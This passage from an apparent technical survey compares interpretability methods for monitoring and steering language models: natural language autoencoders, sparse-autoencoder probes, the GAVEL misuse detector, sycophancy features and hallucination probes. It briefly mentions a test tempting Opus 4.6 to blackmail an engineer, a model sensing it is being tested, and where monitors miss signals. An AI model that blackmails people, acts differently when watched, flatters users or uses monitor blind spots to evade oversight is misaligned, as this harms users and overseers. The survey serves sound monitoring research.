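NLA descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. The researchers found that general themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They checked only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's reasoning are the ones an operator would care about, and they are harder to verify. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

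Sampling can also miss evidence. If only 20 tokens of a 5,000-token reply contain the evidence, a random sample of 50 tokens has about an 18% chance of including any of them. In a test that tempted Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure detected awareness of the test less often than the model expressed it in writing. A larger sample might not have helped much, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

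Checking every token would take a lot of compute. The verbaliser is as large as the model under study, and a description can be almost 500 tokens long. Describing 50 tokens of a reply could require generating almost 25,000 tokens, which another model would then have to read. At 10 milliseconds per token, a single description could take about five seconds, which is far too long to delay each word of a conversation.

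An agent's command could wait five seconds if a probe had already flagged it, and the description might help a person decide whether to allow it. But the false details make the description a poor basis for automatic blocking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest explanations, which they then test by other methods. This approach suits an investigation much better than real-time decisions about whether to block a command. If an investigation finds a property worth watching for, researchers can train a probe to detect it in later traffic.

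Investigators would still have to choose which transcripts to examine. Goodfire mentions a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If an NLA generated 50 descriptions for each, it could produce about 12 trillion tokens, so a monitor that uses less compute would have to narrow the search first.

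## Sparse features as detectors, and as controls for sycophancy

Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an SAE is fast enough to check every token of a reply, and its features often match concepts that people can name. A detector needs only the SAE's encoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the encoder's standard formula:

a = σ(W·x + b)

Here x is the activation, W has one row of weights per feature, b has one constant per feature, and σ turns negative values (and in some designs small positive ones) into zero. Apart from σ, each row works like a linear probe that nobody trained on labels. Suppose an SAE has four features and the activation is (3, 0, 1):

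| Feature | Weights | Constant | Before σ | After σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Apology | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | (−1, 0, 2) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Formal titles | (1, 0, 1) | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest detector uses one feature and fires when, say, flattery exceeds 1.5. Researchers can instead train a classifier on many features. With a weight of 1 on both flattery and formal titles and a constant of −2, the score here is the sigmoid of 1, or 0.73. To classify a whole text, researchers often first take each feature's highest value across all tokens (max-pooling).

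Researchers hoped SAE detectors would improve on plain probes, which combine thousands of unnamed numbers. A person could see which concepts had set off an SAE detector and write rules about them. A detector limited to a few meaningful concepts might also learn fewer accidental patterns from its training data. An SAE's features can also suggest what to look for. Shi and colleagues note that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 33.5 million features, included some for deception, sycophancy and flaws in computer code. However, these were hand-picked examples, and nobody measured how well they worked as detectors.

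*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests detectors that learn from safe text alone and flag whatever looks unusual. Switching one such method from raw activations to SAE features raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The gain is large, but the score is still well below what probes usually achieve with labelled examples.

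### The record against plain probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared methods of monitoring activations on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their data included about 2,600 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, 10,000 correct and incorrect answers to difficult factual questions, and about 10,000 film reviews. They trained on up to 80% of each dataset.

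The plain probe read the last token of the text. The prompted probe, like Anthropic's suffix probe, appended a question about the text and read the question's last token. The SAE probe max-pooled about half a million features, kept the 1,000 that differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a linear classifier to them. As a baseline, Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o the question directly and compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No".

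| Detector | Extra work for each text | When it was a good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Another pass through the model | No labelled examples |
| Prompted probe | Another pass through the model | Few labelled examples, or unfamiliar text |
| SAE probe | The SAE's encoder | Many labelled examples and no time for another pass |
| Plain probe | Almost none | Many labelled examples and no SAE |

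With enough examples, every kind of probe could beat asking the model, and the gap was widest for incorrect answers. The SAE probe usually beat the plain one, and ten features were enough to make it competitive for harassment. On film reviews, the SAE probe did worse than the plain one when examples were scarce. The last token probably sums up the reviewer's verdict, while max-pooling also keeps earlier remarks, such as praise for the acting in a review that ends by calling the film dull.

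The SAE probe's advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar text. Tillman and Mossing tested probes trained on English on other languages, and similarly tested transfer across chats and single messages. For a given accuracy on familiar text, the SAE probe transferred worse than the plain probe in two of four comparisons, while the prompted probe did at least as well as the plain one in all four. Tillman and Mossing also mention, but did not formally test, that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best detectors.

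Google DeepMind's interpretability team had expected SAEs to help most on unfamiliar text. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) tested them on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of them wrapped in jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked for synonyms of its key words.

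A linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and although about 20 features together could, they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the activations the SAE reconstructed than on the originals, so the SAE was discarding information the task needed.

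The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority but keep them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. SAE features had already revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the team's data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Fixing this flaw may have helped the plain probes too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

The researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe transfer, and that the test therefore measured whether classifiers that use few concepts transfer better. A team member replied that people need to detect things like harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the reason. The reply matters more for someone choosing a monitor.

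A named feature can fail because of absorption. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a feature that fires on words beginning with S stays silent on "short", because a separate feature for that word already carries the information. A feature for weapons could likewise miss one particular weapon. An SAE may also miss many features entirely. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

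The broader evidence also favours plain probes for concepts named in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of 500 concepts in which five methods trained on labelled examples all beat SAE features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested conditions that might suit SAEs better, including scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets but lost to logistic regression on average in each condition. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, describes several early gains that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

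At least one production system is an exception. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained it on synthetic messages. SAE probes transferred to real messages much better than plain probes, and Rakuten deployed them. The messages were in Japanese and English, and the SAE probes had no advantage in a separate test on English alone. A small fine-tuned text model matched them at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when partial matches counted. The probes read a small model running beside the agent, so they do much the same job as a text monitor.

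### Readable rules without an SAE

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) obtains readable rules by choosing the concepts first. The researchers defined 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or telling someone to click a link. A language model wrote example sentences for each element, and the guarded model revised them with an instruction to think about the concept. The researchers recorded the outputs of the guarded model's attention layers and trained one small network to recognise all 23 elements as the model writes.

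An operator then combines the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing is:

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

The detector fires once the required elements have appeared anywhere in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation. The operator can change its rule without any retraining and can see which tokens triggered it.

On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse, with almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about similar subjects. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse reached 0.97 but flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL by reading plain text, but diluting the harmful content with harmless chatter reduced its detection rate to as low as 12%, while GAVEL still detected over 85% in every category. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time per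 token.

However, GAVEL also flagged 8.8% of general conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. At the higher rate, a gate would stop 88,000 of every million harmless conversations. Part of the reason may be that the rules are too broad. A shop's newsletter with a request to click a link satisfies the phishing rule, and any content the model creates about electoral politics satisfies the rule against election propaganda. An operator can see this by reading the rules, and can then tighten them.

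GAVEL's rules can also be set to stop, replace or steer a reply, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) still described GAVEL as a research project.

### Choosing features by degrees of flattery

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether one set of SAE features could both detect and control sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The test questions come with a personal profile that hints at the answer the user would like. In one, a liberal politician from Seattle asks how serious a problem offensive speech is.

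The researchers prompted a model for a neutral reply, which they called level 0. They then had it rewrite the reply three times to be more sycophantic (levels +1 to +3) and, separately, three times to be more dismissive (levels −1 to −3). They ran these replies through Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 of 32, and kept the features that satisfied this condition:

mean at 0 ≤ mean at +1 ≤ mean at +2 ≤ mean at +3

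Each mean is the feature's average strength over all replies at that level. A feature with averages of 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.0 qualifies, but one with 0.2, 2.5, 0.4 and 3.0 does not, even though comparing only levels 0 and +3 would rate them equally. The same condition in the other direction selects features for dismissiveness.

Bohacek and colleagues argue that a feature that tracks the degree of a behaviour is more likely to be a cause of it. But steady trends were not rare in these replies. At layer 19, the averages of 32% of the raw values in the residual stream also rose or fell steadily across the levels.

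The levels also tracked flattery much better than agreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, a language model rated overt flattery at 1.2 for level 0 and 4.0 for every level above it. Replies at those higher levels open with phrases like "Dearest All-Powerful Visionary". The rating for agreement with the user's beliefs fell from 1.56 at level 0 to 0.96 at level +3. Similarly, the combined strength of the selected features had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery but only 0.03 with agreement, which is below the average for random features. A detector built on these features might miss a model that confirms a user's mistake without flattering them.

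The SAE's automatic feature labels were little help. One feature was labeled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", but in these replies it responded to long lists of compliments, so someone searching the labels for sycophancy would have missed it.

### Reading the features

The researchers trained classifiers on the selected features to label replies as sycophantic, neutral or dismissive. They used logistic regression, the method behind most linear probes, and a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the original questions and on three new subjects.

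| Detector | Original questions | Non-US policy | Office life | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features, SVM | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Selected features, logistic regression | 96.7% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Unselected features, SVM | 90.0% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Unselected features, logistic regression | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 54.8% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 86.8% |

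Gemini's low scores are weak evidence about text monitors, because the "correct" label was the level that the prompt had asked for. Gemini rated the supposedly neutral replies 6 on average, on a scale from −10 to +10, but calling such a reply sycophantic was scored as a mistake.

Selecting features helped the SVM on every subject, but it helped logistic regression on only two of the new ones. Judging by the percentages, each new subject probably had only 60 replies, so the difference between 90.0% and 98.3% would be five replies. Detection didn't require an SAE, since logistic regression on the raw activations at the same layer reached 95.2% in a separate test on the original questions.

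### Turning the features down

Bohacek and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama less sycophantic. The first, clamping, sets the selected features to zero:

x′ = Dec(f′) + (x − Dec(f))

Here f lists the strengths of all the features, f′ is the same list with the selected ones set to zero, and Dec is the decoder, which turns a list of strengths back into an activation. The term in brackets restores whatever the SAE failed to capture. Since the decoder only adds up feature directions and a constant, the formula simplifies to:

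x′ = x − Σ_j f_j·d_j

The sum runs over the selected features, and d_j is the direction of feature j. Clamping therefore removes exactly what those features contribute and changes nothing when none of them is active, so in this sense it has a built-in detector.

The second method subtracts a fixed amount from each feature, equal to the difference between its averages in sycophantic and dismissive replies. If those averages are 3 and 0.5, the method subtracts 2.5. A feature at 1 then falls to −1.5, whereas clamping would have stopped it at 0, so this method actively pushes the model towards dismissiveness.

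Language models then judged replies to 50 of the original questions for three signs of sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect and accepting the user's framing. The score is the share of these signs present, so lower is better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions not to be sycophantic (two versions) | 0.33 and 0.37 |
| Clamping selected features (five sets) | 0.33 to 0.48 |
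| Subtracting from selected features (five sets) | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Steering along a direction in the raw activations | 0.43 |
| SAE features chosen by simple contrast (two methods) | 0.45 and 0.47 |

The best clamp, at 0.33, did as well as the best written instruction. But it was the best of ten variants, which averaged 0.40, close to the 0.43 for steering raw activations. With only 50 questions, the gap between 0.33 and 0.43 is about twice its standard error, without correcting for the choice of the best variant. The comparison also omits the unsteered model, so the total reduction in sycophancy is unknown.

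The effect on quality is also unclear because the researchers didn't report how steering affected accuracy or general ability. In their example of successful steering, the Seattle politician offers two answers, A and B, and the steered model picks "C". Clamping adds about 10% to the model's computation, roughly as much as the short instructions did.

### Whether the selection did the work

The same features worked for both detection and steering here, at least for flattery. The best evidence that the selection method mattered is that features chosen by simple contrast from the same SAE steered less well. But the steering test had no random set of features as a control, and the advantage is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

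Arad and colleagues offer stronger evidence that the choice of features matters for control. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. They measured the second property by strengthening each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking how probable its associated words became. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, features rarely scored highly on both properties. Strengthening an input feature for "primary" eventually made the model repeat "school" over and over, while strengthening an output feature for "hair" produced readable sentences about hair.

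Dropping the features with the weakest effect on output raised a steering score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Selecting features by graded replies still relies on correlation, because it doesn't test what happens when a feature is changed. One SAE feature, for example, detected invented entities but had no effect on the model's behaviour when changed. A test for such effects would be easy to add to the sycophancy method, since Arad and colleagues' version takes only one pass through the model per feature.

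## Invented facts, where accurate detectors steer poorly

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a birthplace for an athlete who never existed or a court case that nobody filed. Probes can detect many of these hallucinations, but attempts to steer a model to the right answer have mostly failed. The same sparse features worked for both detecting and controlling flattery, but with invented facts, detection and control often need different directions, and sometimes no direction can produce the right answer.

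### Why the best detector can be a poor control

Suppose researchers record activations for true and false statements. Call the average for true statements μ₁ and the average for false ones μ₀. A detector that measured along the difference, μ₁ − μ₀, would seem the obvious choice. But activations also vary a great deal within each group, and a good detector has to ignore that variation. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. If both groups have the same Σ and follow bell curves, the best linear detector is:

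w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Within each group, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The averages differ by (1, 0), so the first number tends to be higher for true statements, while the second alone separates the groups no better than chance. The formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.9), about 42° away from the difference between the averages. Subtracting the second number cancels most of the noise in the first because it rises and falls with that noise. Using this direction instead of (1, 0) raises the detector's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

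Steering depends on something else. For a small push, adding αv to the activation changes the behaviour by roughly:

change in behaviour ≈ α g·v

Here g is the gradient, which lists how strongly the behaviour responds to a small increase in each number in the activation. g depends on what the later layers do with the activation, and it doesn't appear in the formula for w. If g is (0.9, 1), then g·w is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so pushing along the best detector does nothing, while pushing along (1, 0) works. If g is (0, 1), pushing along (1, 0) does nothing, and pushing along the detector changes the behaviour in the wrong direction.

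The difference between the averages is usually a better guess for steering, since it is how activations change, on average, between false and true statements.

### Steering towards true answers

The best-known early attempt compared both directions. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the researchers trained a separate truth probe on every head. The best one classified 83% of answers correctly. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed each head's output at every generated token:

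new output = old output + α·s·v

The direction v has length 1, s is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v, and α sets the strength. This steering is always on, so it doesn't respond to a flag.

The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to comment. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, went from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA itself, the researchers tried several directions, each at its best strength:

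| Direction added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The probes' weights | 34.8% |
| Difference between averages | 42.3% |

The probes' weights did only slightly better than a random direction, as the geometry would suggest.

Alpaca's large gain may have come partly from more careful wording, because the share of questions for which it rated a true answer as the most probable rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. Stronger steering also made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often. TruthfulQA suits the method because a model has probably seen both the myth and its correction in training, so steering only has to make the correction more likely. On three other question sets, all multiple-choice, Li and colleagues found gains of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

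Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, repeated the comparison on newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and included the directions in between:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the formula accounts for the covariance. With λ = 0 the formula gives the best detector, and as λ grows the result approaches the difference between the averages. In the two-number example, λ = 1 reduces the angle from 42° to 24°, and λ = 9 reduces it to 5°. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the strength of each push until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

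For truthfulness, the best detectors had an AUROC of about 0.96 but shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the averages did. The angle between the two directions was roughly 63° to 76° across the experiments. For the sentiment of reviews, the best detectors steered about as well as the difference between the averages, and directions in between steered better than either. When the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering, the in-between directions lost this advantage in two of the three models and kept a smaller one in the third. Still, the best detector was not the best direction for steering either property in any of the three models.

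### Output format and imaginary places in Gemma 2 2B

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026) compares a behaviour that is easy to steer with one that is hard to steer. It uses Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers.

The easy case was output format. When the researchers asked for JSON, a standard data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. A model scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying the final activation by that token's row of weights, so adding the row to the activation raises the token's score. The researchers took the row for an opening brace and subtracted the row for a code fence.

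Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every reply and left valid JSON. The added vector was only 0.6% of the activation's length, and none of 100 random directions had the same effect. Measuring activations along the same direction also separated replies with fences from those without.

This success is less surprising than it looks because the direction is, apart from some rescaling, the gradient g for the choice between those two tokens. The reported angle of 0° between detection and control is also expected, because the researchers used one vector for both. When they instead built a detector from average activations, it was almost perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format.

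Questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", were the hard case. The model made up an answer to about 70% of them. A linear probe perfectly separated 50 of these questions from 50 questions about real things, with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. This was partly easy because the names look invented. The length of the name's list of numbers before the first layer was enough on its own to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly, so the signal doesn't depend only on strange spelling.

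The researchers also built their control, a refusal direction, from token rows. It raises the scores of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and lowers those of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They compared it with two detecting directions. One raises the scores of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and lowers those of confident ones such as "Paris". The other is the difference between the average activations for imaginary and real things. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Both detectors were nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines of 0.12 (about 83°) for the token-based one and −0.06 for the activation-based one.

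| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding the token-based detecting direction | Invented answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Adding the activation-based detecting direction | Invented answers became more common |
| Strengthening a sparse feature for unfamiliar names up to 50 times | Refusals didn't change |
| Switching off the 500 neurons that best told the questions apart | No change in behaviour |

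The first row shows a partial success, with no refusals of real questions. "Failed control" fairly describes the other three. The activation-based direction is a difference between averages. That choice worked best for truthfulness, but here it made the results worse.

The researchers then tried rotating the token-based detecting direction towards the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse

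Here d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to d_detect. With θ = 15°, the result is 97% of the detecting direction plus 26% of the refusal part. They tested it on 115 new questions:

| Questions | Before | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 obvious fakes | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 subtle fakes, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora | 13% refused | 60% refused |
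| 55 real questions | None newly refused | 1 newly refused |

For the subtle fakes, refusals rose from 4 to 18. The measured false positive rate is 1.8%, but this is based on one case in 55, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 10%.

### What the rotation and the angle explain

The test on new questions compares the rotated direction only with no steering, so it can't show that the rotation helped. The closest comparison is an earlier trial with questions about 20 imaginary things, which applied every direction at the same strength. The model refused 60% of the questions without steering, 85% with the unrotated detecting direction and 90% with the 15° rotation, so the last two differ by one question. Even a 90° rotation, which leaves nothing of the detecting direction, gave 80%. Steering clearly made refusals more common, but there is no good evidence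 that the angle mattered.

The cosine of 0.12 also has a simpler explanation than the one the researchers give. They found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and treat this small positive number as a stable property of language models. But the two word lists overlap. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while "It" is raised by one and lowered by the other. If all the token rows were equally long and at right angles to each other, the overlap alone would produce a cosine of:

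(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / (0.63 × 0.71) ≈ 0.11

Real token rows don't meet these conditions exactly, so this is a rough estimate. It suggests the directions are otherwise almost unrelated, which supports the main claim of a gap between detection and control. But it also means the agreement between models may come mostly from using the same words each time.

The cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work, as the paper concludes. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about imaginary things without any steering. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40%, and steering with the rotated direction raised this to 93% on a set of 15 questions. Gemma 2 9B had almost the same cosine as the 2B model but was harder to steer, though the paper gives no figures for this. This suggests the method may not work as well on larger models.

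The researchers suggest that a better test is whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The controlling direction's AUROC was close to 1 for format and about 0.7 for imaginary things. An operator can run this test only after finding a direction that controls the behaviour.

An earlier experiment on the same model had more success. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched an SAE for features that respond to unfamiliar players, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the best one made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The effect was weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

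A sparse feature can both detect unfamiliar names and cause refusals, even though the feature in the June study did only the first. The strength of the push may explain part of the difference. Ferrando and colleagues used a push about twice as long as the activation, compared with about a fifth of its length for the rotated direction. The layer may also matter. Their best features were in the middle layers, and strengthening one reduced later heads' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it. The feature in the June study was at layer 22, where much of that retrieval may already be over.

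### No corrections in 42 settings

A refusal is easier to produce than a correct answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could turn wrong answers into right ones. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. To steer each model, they took the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried three strengths in each direction, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting.

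The probes in this study were also fairly weak detectors. The researchers compared them with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer, adjusted for length:

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
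| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper reports a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B in its abstract and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B in its text, but the scores in its results table differ by 0.101 and 0.081.

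Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is that it can flag a question before the reply begins. However, their probes were even weaker at that point, with an AUROC of at most 0.663. An uncertainty score is also available then, since prefill produces a probability for every possible first token. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on obscure facts, their probe was generally better than first-token uncertainty at finding questions the model couldn't answer, but no better at telling hesitant mistakes from confident ones.

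Steering corrected none of the roughly 2,400 wrong answers that the seven models gave in total. This is suspicious because even a random push usually turns a few wrong answers into right ones by luck, so the steering may have hardly changed the answers at all. Roy and colleagues changed only one position in one layer, although they also mention trying the final layer with the same result. Li and colleagues, by contrast, changed 48 attention heads at every token. The experiment is good evidence against this particular kind of steering, but Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind might succeed.

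### Can steering supply a missing fact?

Even a much better method would be limited because it would use the same steering vector for every question, whatever the right answer. The vector can make a model more cautious or more inclined towards true statements, but it can't contain hundreds of separate birthplaces. At best, it leads the model to output a different one of its own candidate answers.

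Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 48% and Canberra 45%. A small push towards truth could move Canberra ahead. But if the question is where a minor footballer was born, and the training data didn't include it, the model may divide the probability among hundreds of towns. No general push can pick out the right one. Someone could build a vector for that one question, but they would already need to know the answer.

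Sadeghi and Becker estimated how often a model that answered wrongly could also produce the right answer. They put 4,000 questions to each of three models and sampled five more answers to every question. Only 71, 33 and 35 questions had a wrong first answer and a right one among the samples, which is at most about 14% of any model's wrong answers. The true share is somewhat higher, because five samples often miss an unlikely answer. Steering towards "unknown" corrected the answers to 11%, 3% and 3% of these questions, but these few corrections look like luck, because random steering corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

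The same steering was much better at making the models say that they didn't know. The table shows how many percentage points it added to the share of such replies:

| Model | Hesitant mistakes | Confident mistakes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

A mistake counted as confident if the model repeated it in at least four of the five samples, and as hesitant if it did so in at most two. Steering helped mainly with hesitant mistakes and left most of the confident ones in place.

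Missing facts can't explain every failure, though. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The prompt contained everything the model needed. A probe separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. They then steered the model along the difference between the hazards it had caught and those it had missed. At the highest strength, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught before. Strengthening 20 sparse features had no effect.

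The gap between detection and behaviour is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A program searched the model's replies for keywords to decide whether it had flagged a hazard, and a better version of that program raised the model's score from 45% to 73%. The probe's task was also easier than it seems. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

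Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, instead of trying to make the model correct itself.

### Stopping at an invented name

A gate for invented facts needs to find exactly where a reply goes wrong, since one paragraph can contain ten correct details and one false one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes. They looked for invented names, dates and citations, which are easier to mark in a text than false claims in general.

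The training data came from long, detailed replies written by several models. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date or citation in the replies and labelled it as supported or not. In a test with 904 deliberately inserted errors, this labelling procedure caught 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the correct details.

A label covers a whole phrase, but often only part of the phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may be in the last two digits. The researchers therefore combined two penalties in training:

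loss = (1 − ω) × token penalties + ω × phrase penalties

The token penalties compare every token's score with its label. The phrase penalties use only the highest score in each phrase, so the probe can flag "02" without also flagging "born". During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to phrases.

On long replies from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented facts with an AUROC of 0.87. Adding a small set of trainable weights to the model, a technique called LoRA, raised this to 0.90. The model's uncertainty about its next token scored only 0.71. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, also scored 0.71 despite needing much more compute. Asking two Llama models whether a sentence contained a hallucination gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68.

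Probes did much better in these results than in those of Roy and colleagues, probably in part because they were trained on about 25,000 labelled replies instead of 500 questions. Reply length also matters. On short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, next-token uncertainty scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. In long text, next-token uncertainty is less informative because it can come from the choice of wording rather than from a factual error.

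The added weights can change the model itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes to the model's predictions during training raised accuracy to 71.2%, with almost no loss in detection.

Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model could detect invented details in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's. The model reading the text didn't write it, so the signal in its activations can't have caused the error. Such a probe may be recognising doubtful text, which would help explain why steering along its direction does so little.

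The researchers then connected the probe to an action. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the reply and answered "I don't know" instead. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, their percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answer | 549 | 95 |
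| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The gate removed 83% of the wrong answers, far more than any steering experiment corrected, but it also removed 55% of the right ones. Among the questions the system still answered, accuracy rose from 28% to 50%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for a real product.

Long replies would be harder still. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best probes caught about 70% of invented details. If a reply contains 30 correct details and the errors are independent, the probe has a 96% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. A gate that stopped the reply at the first flag would cut off almost every long answer. Better detectors may reduce the problem, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports improvements from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

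An operator could also respond to a flag without ending the reply, for instance by marking the doubtful name for the reader. Roy and colleagues suggest using a flag to trigger a search for relevant documents before the model answers. The search would delay the reply but could supply a fact the model never had.

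## How researchers search for a place where an intervention works

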